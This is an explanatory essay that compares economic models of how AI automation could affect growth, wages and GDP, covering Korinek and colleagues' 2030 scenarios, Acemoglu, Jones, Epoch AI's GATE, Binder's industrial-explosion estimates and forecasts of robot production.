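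Several other assumptions cause little error over three and a half years but would cause much more over thirty. One is that AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy larger, since society spends a given share of GDP on research. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent, the research budget also rises by 5 percent, and TFP growth rises from 1.00 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. The effect builds slowly, and in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path. The same increase in research, if it lasted, would eventually raise the stock by about 10 percent, so about 94 percent of the effect comes after the end date.

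The new ideas also raise only the productivity of the work people still do. They don't improve AI or automate more tasks. Korinek and colleagues point out that this rules out the runaway growth found in some other models, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They describe their innovation effects as "likely a lower bound". Leaving out this feedback loop is easier to defend in a model that stops in 2030, because even a strong loop takes time to build up, but it could be the most important omission in a model that ran to 2050.

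AI progress is also an assumption in the model. Many people at AI companies expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Users can represent this in the model only through the number they enter for the gain per use. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, notes that the extreme scenario would probably require both recursive self-improvement and fast adoption. Users can therefore estimate how such progress would affect wages and GDP, but not whether it will happen. Field trials and current usage give some idea of what AI might add to productivity by 2030. For 2050, the five inputs would be almost pure guesswork, and the results would mostly reflect those guesses.

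The model also assumes that new ideas make labor, but not machines, more productive. Korinek and colleagues chose this assumption because it gives steady growth without AI. They report that letting ideas improve both makes little difference by 2030 but would matter more over longer periods. This is because a labor-only improvement adds less as labor's share of income falls. When workers earn 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in ideas adds about 0.6 percent to TFP. At the extreme scenario's 45 percent labor share it adds 0.45 percent, and in a fully automated economy it would add nothing.

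A related omission may be more serious, because the model allows newly automated tasks to keep improving but not the tasks that machines already performed before 2024. Jones and Tonetti found that such improvement is central to past growth. By their estimate, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automating a task adds almost nothing at first, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a worker for that task. The main benefit comes afterward and grows each year, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, they calculate, the American private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. A short-run model can leave out part of this process without much error, but over decades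 the process accounts for most of the growth.

### How quickly the economy can add capital

The extreme scenario requires a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Whether investors would supply that much, and at what price, depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage increase in the capital stock when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity at 3 in every year and every scenario.

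The number is a compromise between a long-run value and a five-year one. An earlier study by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo implies a long-run value of about 6, which economies take decades to reach. Five years of saving at historical rates would imply a value below 3. Korinek and colleagues lean toward the higher value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance in world markets and build in a year or two. They reran the two larger scenarios with other values to check how much the results depend on this choice.

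| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 21.3% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3 (main results) | 8.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 37.2% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Infinite | 10.0% | 43.3% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

All figures are for 2030 and relative to the no-AI path. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain is twice as large at the highest elasticity as at the lowest, and the effect on wages changes sign. Owners of capital can charge more for it when it is scarce, and collect most of the gain from automation. If capital is plentiful, machines become cheap and the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

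The true elasticity almost certainly rises with time, because factories, power plants and data centers take years to build. A value of 3 might be too high for 2027 and too low for 2045, so a model with one fixed value suits only a narrow range of dates. The model also leaves out how households decide how much to save. In an economy that grows by 15 percent a year, people expect to be much richer soon and have less reason to save now, which would push up the return investors demand. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this link could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it.

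### What the reviewers objected to

Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Benjamin Moll, commented on an early draft, and two of their criticisms changed the model. Several argued that AI might raise the return to capital, and several that wages in the occupations most exposed to AI might diverge from wages in other occupations. The scenarios now include both effects.

Anthropic lists other objections that remain open. The model does not follow individual workers, so it can estimate only roughly what they lose when displaced. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Several wanted a clearer warning that the model leaves out demand from data center construction, which is already under way and so affects the early years most. Reviewers also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment,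 while others thought the modest scenario understates effects already visible.

More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. This objection bears most directly on the choice of horizon. It remains unanswered, but it has little effect on results that stop at 2030, because AI's effect on ideas is so small by then that even doubling it would barely change the results for that year. If AI's contribution to research is large and grows over time, however, it could dominate everything else in the model by 2040.

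### Ten years, twenty years and a generation

Other economists have chosen later end dates, for different reasons.

| Work | How far it looks | Main basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Start of 2030 | The model: no rapid progress in robotics |
| Acemoglu | 10 years | The inputs: how much work firms will automate within a decade |
| RAND, an American research organization | 2045 | A choice of how far to run the simulations |
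| Jones | 25 to 30 years | The question: how the world will change within a generation |

Acemoglu estimates a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, using essentially the same formula as the worked example above. None of the formula's four inputs is a length of time, so the total gain is 0.66 percent whether the change takes five years (0.13 points a year) or twenty (0.03 points a year). The ten-year horizon affects the result only through the inputs, because the share of tasks "worth automating" has to mean the share worth automating within the decade.

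Extending Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 2060 would be a mistake. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator lets users change the inputs and the number of years, and the center warns that the annual rate does not apply after the chosen period. A forecast for the second decade would need new inputs because AI would by then be able to do different tasks at different costs.

The formula has a validity limit, which depends on the size of the effect. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that in an efficient economy a small productivity gain in one task raises total productivity by the gain multiplied by that task's share of spending. This becomes inaccurate for large gains, because a task that gets much cheaper also shrinks as a share of spending. For a gain as small as Acemoglu's, the error is negligible. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a gain of 0.144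 from AI's direct effect on tasks, and the more exact version gives 0.122. If AI made all cognitive work twenty times as productive, the formula would give 1.12 and the exact version 0.69. The formula would therefore remain accurate for decades if AI's effects stayed small, but might fail within a few years if they became large.

RAND's simulations run to 2045. There is no mathematical reason to stop in that year, because a growth simulation can continue for as long as its equations give finite answers. Over about twenty years, robots, new power plants and AI-led research have time to matter, so a model must either include them or state that it excludes them.

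The period of 25 to 30 years comes from Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economic future. He explains that this is roughly one generation. A child born today will have grown up by then, and someone who has just started work will be well into a career. The period is thus based on what readers may want to know about their own lives, much as the 75-year projections for Social Security are based on the promises the government has made.

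Jones describes two possible futures for that period, deliberately chosen as opposite extremes. In one, AI speeds up growth, starting with software, where progress is already easy to see. The research organization METR measures how long a person would need to do the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. That length rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by the middle of 2026. In this future, AI then takes over AI research, and millions of AI systems start working on science and engineering. They design better robots, with people at first carrying out the physical experiments, and eventually machines can do nearly all cognitive and physical work. Growth accelerates in standard growth models of this case, and in some versions it exceeds 10 percent a year.

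In the other future, AI resembles earlier technologies. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for six decades, or some 35 percent a year, without a lasting rise in American economic growth. Major inventions also spread slowly. Factory owners who replaced steam with electricity had to reorganize their plants, and sometimes move them, before they could benefit from using many small motors instead of one large engine. AI may need similar changes, which could take decades.

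Jones considers both futures plausible and expects the outcome to fall between them. Weak links would delay the large gains, but growth might still exceed 5 percent a year once machines had taken over nearly all the remaining human tasks. He stresses that nobody knows what automating intelligence will ultimately do, and that his own account may be wrong in many ways. He wrote the essay before Anthropic contacted him about a job, and has worked there since June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford.

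Jones looks a generation ahead, which is long enough to include the robots that Korinek and colleagues leave out, but his forecast is less precise. He gives no year-by-year path for GDP, and he offers reasons to take both of his two futures seriously but no way to choose between them. Over 30 years, output grows by about 80 percent if annual growth is 2 percent, and more than seventeenfold if it is 10 percent.

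The timing is also open to interpretation. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay, writing at Conversable Economist, concludes that the effects on growth will probably look modest for a decade or two. But Jones also co-authored the scenario in which growth reaches 15.4 percent by 2030. The two are compatible because the scenario assumes that AI will be doing half of all cognitive work by then, and it has no assigned probability. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two works could get a very different idea of what Jones expects.

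Jones's model with Christopher Tonetti makes fewer such assumptions about the pace of automation, which in the model depends on the supply of new ideas. It can also run much further, with growth reported as late as 2075 when AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. In an earlier version of the model, from February 2026, full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries. Simulations of this kind cannot continue past the date when income becomes infinite, and that date can move by more than a century when the assumptions change.

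## Why very fast growth breaks standard models

Economists built their growth models to explain economies that grow by a few percent a year. At that rate, a wrong parameter or a rough approximation may barely affect a forecast for decades, but it can ruin one within ten years if the economy grows by 15 or 30 percent a year.

### Small differences in one parameter

One equation is enough to show the problem:

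dY/dt = a × Y^(1+ε)

Here Y is output, dY/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a sets the starting growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of a × Y^ε. As the economy gets larger, this rate stays constant if ε (epsilon) is zero, rises if ε is positive, and falls if ε is negative. The value of ε depends mainly on returns to scale, and nobody knows it for an economy in which machines do most of the work. In the table, every path starts with output of 1 and growth of 15 percent.

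| ε | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 13 years | Growth rate in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 9% |
| 0 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 14.5 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 16 | 1,600 | 60% |

After five years the highest output is about a third above the lowest. After 13 years it is about 400 times the lowest.

If growth started at 2 percent instead, output after ten years would be 1.21 times its starting level with the lowest ε and 1.23 times with the highest. Ten years of data from that economy would give almost no information about ε. The starting growth rate and the elapsed time enter this equation only as their product, so a ten-year forecast that starts at 15 percent is exactly as sensitive to ε as a 75-year forecast that starts at 2 percent.

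With an ε of 0.5, the equation gives infinite output after 13.3 years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No economy can produce infinite output from a finite amount of matter and energy, so the equation must stop applying at some earlier date, but that date can't be calculated from the equation itself.

Suppose growth can never exceed 60 percent a year, perhaps because factories take time to build. The path with an ε of 0.5 doesn't reach that limit until year ten, so forecasters couldn't tell from the first ten years of data whether the limit exists. With the limit, output in year 13.3 is 118 times its starting level instead of infinite.

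Growth models usually represent research with a formula in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Philip Trammell, who wrote the guide to transformative AI with Korinek, told Epoch AI in an interview that this can't be right, because even an unlimited number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. But he thinks the formula could also be too pessimistic, because human researchers lose a lot of time coordinating and a single large AI system might lose much less.

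### Approximations that work only for small changes

Hulten's theorem, the shortcut behind Acemoglu's estimate, is accurate only for small gains, because spending shifts between tasks as their costs change. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the theorem gives a log gain in total factor productivity of 0.144, while the full solution gives 0.126. About 0.004 of the 0.126 comes from new ideas rather than AI's direct effect on tasks.

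At the model's elasticity of 0.5, the share of spending on tasks that AI performs falls from 18 to 13 percent, so the theorem overstates the gain. The next table shows the size of the overstatement for different improvements, using the model's exact formula and leaving out new ideas.

| Productivity on AI's tasks | TFP gain by Hulten's theorem | Exact TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.7% | 1.7% |
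| 2.2× (extreme scenario) | 15% | 13% |
| 10× | 51% | 30% |
| 100× | 129% | 42% |
| Infinite | no limit | 49% |

The error can also go the other way. If the elasticity were 2, spending would shift toward the cheaper tasks, and the exact gain in the extreme scenario would be 0.199 instead of 0.122. Korinek and colleagues avoid the approximation by solving their equations exactly, but the accuracy of their results still depends on the elasticity they assume.

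When growth is very fast, even the choice between annual and continuous compounding matters. At 2 percent for 25 years, the economy grows 1.64-fold with annual compounding and 1.65-fold with continuous compounding. At 30 percent, as Trammell points out, the figures are about 700-fold and 1,800-fold.

### Behavior observed in a slow economy

Korinek and colleagues take their elasticity of 0.5 from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below one to above one. All of these estimates describe how firms responded to modest changes in costs, so they are weak evidence about what firms would do if half of all tasks became nearly free.

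Saving behavior raises the same difficulty. In the standard theory, the return that households require on their savings equals their impatience plus θ (theta) times the growth rate of their consumption. A higher θ means a stronger preference for a steady standard of living. If impatience is 1 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent, the required return is 3 percent with a θ of 1 and 5 percent with a θ of 2. If consumption grows by 15 percent, the required returns are 16 and 31 percent.

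In the extreme scenario, capital earns only 8.3 percent after depreciation in a year when output grows by 15.4 percent. The machines required for that growth might be hard to finance without a lot of foreign investment.

The distribution of income also matters. Economists usually model all households as a single average one, which works tolerably while workers and owners of capital receive roughly constant shares of income. Full automation would move all of labor's income to the owners of capital. The economists Benzell and Fradkin argue in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that the effect on investment would then depend on whether those owners save more or less than workers did.

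Dividing work into tasks may be a poor guide to when growth will arrive. Trammell borrows an example from Pamela Mishkin, an OpenAI researcher who had to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to study it before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Half of her work would count as automated in a task-based model, even though AI saved her no time. Once AI could handle the call as well, both tasks would be automated at the same time. If much work is like this, growth will arrive later and more suddenly than task-based models imply.

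### What GDP measures when the goods change

The models above treat output as a single all-purpose good. Real economies produce millions of different goods, and statisticians need prices to add them up. When prices change a lot, the total depends heavily on which year's prices they use.

AI already poses this problem. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, is growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, while GDP records only the much slower growth in spending. Suppose consumers spend 0.5 percent of their budgets on AI. In one year the amount of AI they get rises twentyfold, their spending on it doubles, and nothing else changes. The economy has then grown by 9.5 percent at the first year's prices but by only about 1 percent at the second year's. The official American method averages the two, which would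 give about 5 percent if statisticians adjusted fully for quality.

The United States used to value every year's output at the prices of one base year. *What do GDP growth curves really mean* explains that a steep fall in computer prices helped persuade American statisticians to abandon that method in the 1990s. They now compare each year with the next and multiply the results together. This approach, called chaining, removes the arbitrary base year but makes measured growth depend on the order in which economic changes happen.

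Trammell describes how this can occur when wealth changes hands. To put numbers on his example, suppose one group of people spends 80 percent of its money on travel and 20 percent on music, and another group does the reverse. The travel lovers hold nearly all the wealth for ten years, then the music lovers hold it for the next ten. Over the 20 years, the supply of each good rises tenfold, one good per decade, so the economy starts and ends in the same state whichever good expands first. If travel expands first, each good expands while it accounts for 80 percent of spending, and measured GDP rises 40-fold, or 20 percent a year. If music expands first, each good expands while it accounts for only 20 percent of spending, and measured GDP rises 2.5-fold, or less than 5 percent a year.

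Chained GDP avoids this problem only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good however rich they become. Otherwise, Trammell says, you could get any growth rate by choosing the right history between the same two endpoints. His example is extreme, but more ordinary changes can matter too. A toy model in *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) has three countries with identical starting and final conditions, and their measured growth ranges from 2 to 3.5 percent. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who interviewed Trammell, replied that physicists also use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as work. That is a fair defense of GDP as a record of what happened, but it helps forecasters less because they would need to predict the path as well as the endpoint.

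New goods also make GDP harder to interpret. Trammell imagines a society that consumes nothing but horses. Its GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses its GDP would exceed that of modern America. Yet most people would prefer the life of a middle-class American to any number of horses.

New goods can also make measured growth look too slow. Each good counts toward growth in proportion to its share of spending, which is small when the good is new and expensive, and small again once it is so plentiful that people hardly want more. Measured growth therefore depends mostly on goods between these two stages, which *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* calls "mid-life" technologies. Even if machines did all the work, some goods would always be at this middle stage, and they might hold measured growth down while daily life changed radically. Trammell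 (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth.

Trammell doubts that the outcome will be quite so strange. He thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times its present rate within 50 years. But a model with one all-purpose good cannot represent any of these effects, so as the mix of goods changes, its "output" diverges further from the GDP that statisticians would publish.

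### How GATE works

Several of these difficulties arise at once in GATE, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a three-step loop.

Investment pays for chips, chip factories, data centers, and research on better hardware and software. These increase "effective compute", the amount of calculation available, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Rapid expansion costs extra, and research has diminishing returns.

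In the model, some compute goes into training AI systems, and the rest runs the trained systems as "digital workers" that automate tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with training compute along an S-shaped curve. According to Benzell and Fradkin, the default curve starts with 10 percent of tasks already automated and reaches 100 percent at 10^36 operations, compared with about 10^27 for the largest training runs when they discussed the model.

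Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and natural resources produce the world's output. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. More output allows more investment in AI, and the loop repeats.

### The 2027 forecast

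Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default settings give world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent that year at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds.

Current data show no sign of such a surge. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (September 2026) put growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario at more than seven times the current American rate, which implies that the American economy is growing about 2 percent a year. World growth has recently averaged about 3 percent, so it would have to rise nearly eightfold to reach GATE's figure for 2027.

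The model's investment figures are just as unrealistic. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The planner spends so much to bring forward full automation, which would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Real investors keep only part of the benefit of their research, and they can't be sure that automation will succeed.

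Epoch AI added three optional features to its model to represent such obstacles. One lowers the private reward for research, another makes investors uncertain how much work AI can ever automate, and the third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above the real figure. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main reason for the gap.

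Epoch AI's documentation describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the software may fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, so users who get a strange result should change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes sharply.

### What happens after the last task

GATE's developers warn that the model is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. Training compute is valuable in the model mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do. Once that share reaches 100 percent, more training brings no further benefit, and the planner stops allocating compute to it.

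Benzell remarks that GATE basically "gives up" after full automation. People might keep training AI systems to do things no human can do, such as designing machines too complicated for any engineer to understand, but GATE cannot represent this work because its list of tasks is fixed. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, so even perfect digital scientists in the model could not invent a better turbine or a new drug.

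GATE is therefore not valid beyond full automation, whether that occurs in 2035 or 2100. A slowdown in the model after that date is not evidence that actual growth would slow.

### What outside economists said about GATE

Epoch AI published a largely favorable review by the economist Ben Golub. He praised the model for distinguishing between better chips, which help only newly installed equipment, and better software, which improves the whole stock at once. To his knowledge, no earlier work had made this distinction. He also liked the model's attention to physical limits and bottlenecks.

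Golub mainly criticized the fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI system that handles routine work today makes experienced professionals more valuable, but a better one might supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and machines could change during the period the model covers. He also asked how the results would change if trends such as software efficiency doubling about every 16 months eventually leveled off, and he wanted more discussion of the new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones.

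Benzell and Fradkin object that GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Most tasks may be fairly easy to replace with others, but a few essential ones could hold back the whole economy. They also found the dates sensitive to a setting that nobody can measure, which controls how much additional compute separates the first automated tasks from the last. When Fradkin lowered it from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028.

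Trammell considers the link between compute and automation the biggest source of uncertainty. Nobody knows whether any particular amount of compute would be enough to automate everything, and he called the curve leading up to that point "totally made up". Ho, who worked on GATE, agreed that it is "pretty made up" but asked what modelers could use instead. Trammell suggested waiting until AI has fully automated some kinds of work, then measuring how the remaining share falls as systems get larger. That would give GATE an empirical basis, but only after part of the transition had happened.

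### Whether the direction can be right when the dates are wrong

Potlogea and Ho argue that GATE can be wrong about 2027 and still be right that automation would greatly speed up growth. Under the default settings, growth exceeds 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and exceeds 30 percent once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. With all three brakes switched on, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. They add that the model has errors in both directions. It leaves out slow adoption by businesses, which would lower growth, but also technological progress outside AI and the possibility that AI systems rapidly improve their own software, which would raise it.

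The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario offers some support, with growth reaching 15.4 percent when AI can do half of all work. The comparison is loose because one model covers the world and the other the United States, but both give double-digit growth well before full automation.

Growth depends on how fast automation happens as well as how far it has gone. In the extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent, almost all of it in under four years. Spread over 30 years, the same gain would add only about one percentage point a year to growth. A model that badly misjudges the timing of automation can therefore get growth rates wrong, even if it correctly predicts the eventual gain in GDP.

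Acceleration under many different settings also doesn't prove much when every setting shares the same assumptions. Benzell chose the most pessimistic compute requirement that GATE's website allowed and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He thinks a useful model should at least allow for the possibility that growth never takes off. GATE rules this out by assuming that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. It also assumes that AI software can replace people in physical work without any robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, gives this assumption as one reason for the model's unrealistic predictions.

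## Robotics and the automation of physical work

Neither GATE nor Korinek and colleagues' model, which stops at 2030, includes robots. A model that covers only cognitive work can describe the early years of a boom, but the physical tasks it leaves out eventually hold back output. How soon that happens depends on how much work is physical and how fast robots take it over.

### The weak-link ceiling

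Imagine an economy in which labor is the only input. Workers spread themselves evenly over many equally important tasks, and the amount of each task, y, starts at 1. If the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, output is

Y = [average of y^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to 1 divided by the average of 1/y, which is the restaurant formula again.

Now suppose machines make a share m of the tasks free. The amount of those tasks becomes infinite, so their terms in the average fall to zero. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1−m) times as much labor. Putting both changes into the formula gives the highest output the economy can reach:

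Y = (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ))

For example, let m and σ both be 0.5. Half of the terms are zero and the other half are 1/2, so the average is 1/4 and output is 4. If m rises to 0.9, a tenth of the terms are nonzero, each equal to 1/10, so the average is 1/100 and output is 100.

| Share of tasks that are free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.7× | 4× | 16× |
| 75% | 4× | 7.2× | 16× | 256× |
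| 90% | 10× | 27× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 95% | 20× | 72× | 400× | 160,000× |

Because the machines' work is already free, only automating more tasks, not improving the machines, can raise output above these limits. With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the limit, so automating one of the last tasks raises it much more than automating one of the first.

These limits assume that displaced workers can change jobs, as the restaurant's cooks can. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* estimates that automating all cognitive labor would add at most about 42 percent to GDP, assuming that this labor accounts for 30 percent of GDP and that everyone else's output stays fixed. If workers could move freely and σ were 0.5, the maximum gain would be about 104 percent.

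The ceiling on output limits how long fast growth can last. If labor were the only input and the work of the 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations became free, output could rise about sevenfold. (The limit on TFP in Korinek and colleagues' model is lower, at 2.6-fold, because machines already do 40 percent of the work there and do not improve at it.) A sevenfold rise takes almost a century at 2 percent growth, so a forecaster could ignore the ceiling, but it takes only 14 years at 15 percent. If robots raised the automated share to 90 percent, growth of 15 percent could continue for 33 years.

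Growth would slow well before output reached the ceiling, because machines reduce the cost of tasks but don't eliminate it. If 90 percent of tasks became a hundred times cheaper, output would rise 28-fold, compared with 100-fold if those tasks were free.

### How quickly factories could make robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, starts from current output and examines how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

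| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Manufacturers started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, manufacturers would be making about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Robotic arms, which factories were already buying in large numbers in the 1990s, show how slowly a mature market can grow.

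Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate the effect of a sudden surge in demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For American tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied this factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise its growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, doubling output every five to eight months. Output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

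This evidence is thin. It covers only six cases, and the growth factor rose more than fourfold for synthetic rubber but by only about a fifth for small attack drones after Russia invaded Ukraine. Demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker might be far larger than demand for any of these goods, but wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks.

The need to build factories delays the start of large-scale robot production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding is unlimited. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, though converting a car factory can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, with 40,000 people to build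 the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which are modest numbers for a large industrial country.

Most components of humanoid robots are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

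They combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. In that scenario, annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 looks clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million looks plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. An estimate based only on the wartime comparisons would have been 10 to 30 million. These forecasts are conditional because the scenario starts from a robot that can do most manual work, which does not yet exist.

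### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots will help make more robots. If they do, labor becomes an input that can be accumulated, and growth depends on how long a robot takes to produce enough value to cover the cost of replacing it.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces human work worth $30 an hour. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year, it does about $263,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

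An owner who spent all those earnings on more robots would have a fleet that grew according to a simple rule:

doubling time = 0.69 × payback time / share of earnings reinvested

With a payback time of six weeks and full reinvestment, the robot fleet would double every four weeks. A whole economy could not grow that fast, because it would also have to produce the steel, motors, machine tools, power plants and buildings that robot production needs. Its growth rate depends on the payback time of the entire industrial system.

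Binder's estimate starts with government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which begins his technical series, adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. It then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers. Finally, it finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest when the economy reinvests all its output, using a calculation that the mathematician John von Neumann devised.

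With factories running at emergency levels, the maximum growth rate is 0.788 per year, compounded continuously, which gives a payback time of about 15 months and a doubling time of between 10 and 11 months. The robots hardly affect the result because they are a small part of the capital. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran at today's pace, output would double in just over two years.

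Construction delays slow growth, because a half-built factory produces nothing. Binder includes these delays and still gets a doubling time well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. A shortage of natural resources could slow growth further. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lets producers change their methods, for example by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months.

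Today's economy has too many services and too few machine tools to double quickly, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Robots may remain unable to do some tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is the weak-link ceiling with an elasticity of zero, the most pessimistic column in the table above. But an economy that doubled every year would reach that ceiling in just over four years. Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by then, but this is a guess about technology that cannot be supported with the input-output tables.

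Chips may be another weak point. A reader of the first part objected that manufacturers might struggle to double production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail.

Binder notes that his figure is in line with a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, describes roughly annual doubling as the result even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. It also covers his view that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that declined to build such an economy would fall behind one that did. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial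 explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair because Binder assumes full automation at the outset, though he points out that a forecast of slow growth implicitly assumes full automation will not happen.

### What robots were doing in 2026

The price of Binder's robot is plausible. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that manufacturers earned an average of about $29,600 per humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026. But no robot on sale can do $30 worth of general manual work every hour. If a $30,000 robot worked half as many hours at a fifth of a person's speed, it would earn about $26,000 a year and take 14 months to pay for itself instead of six weeks.

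Shipments are certainly growing fast. The market research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent on a year earlier, and its rival Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, up almost 300 percent. These rates imply doubling times of about five and six months, so the trend that Denain and Rivière found has continued. The totals are less certain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a third worldwide count of 19,100, but also that a Chinese industry alliance claims Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of that growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

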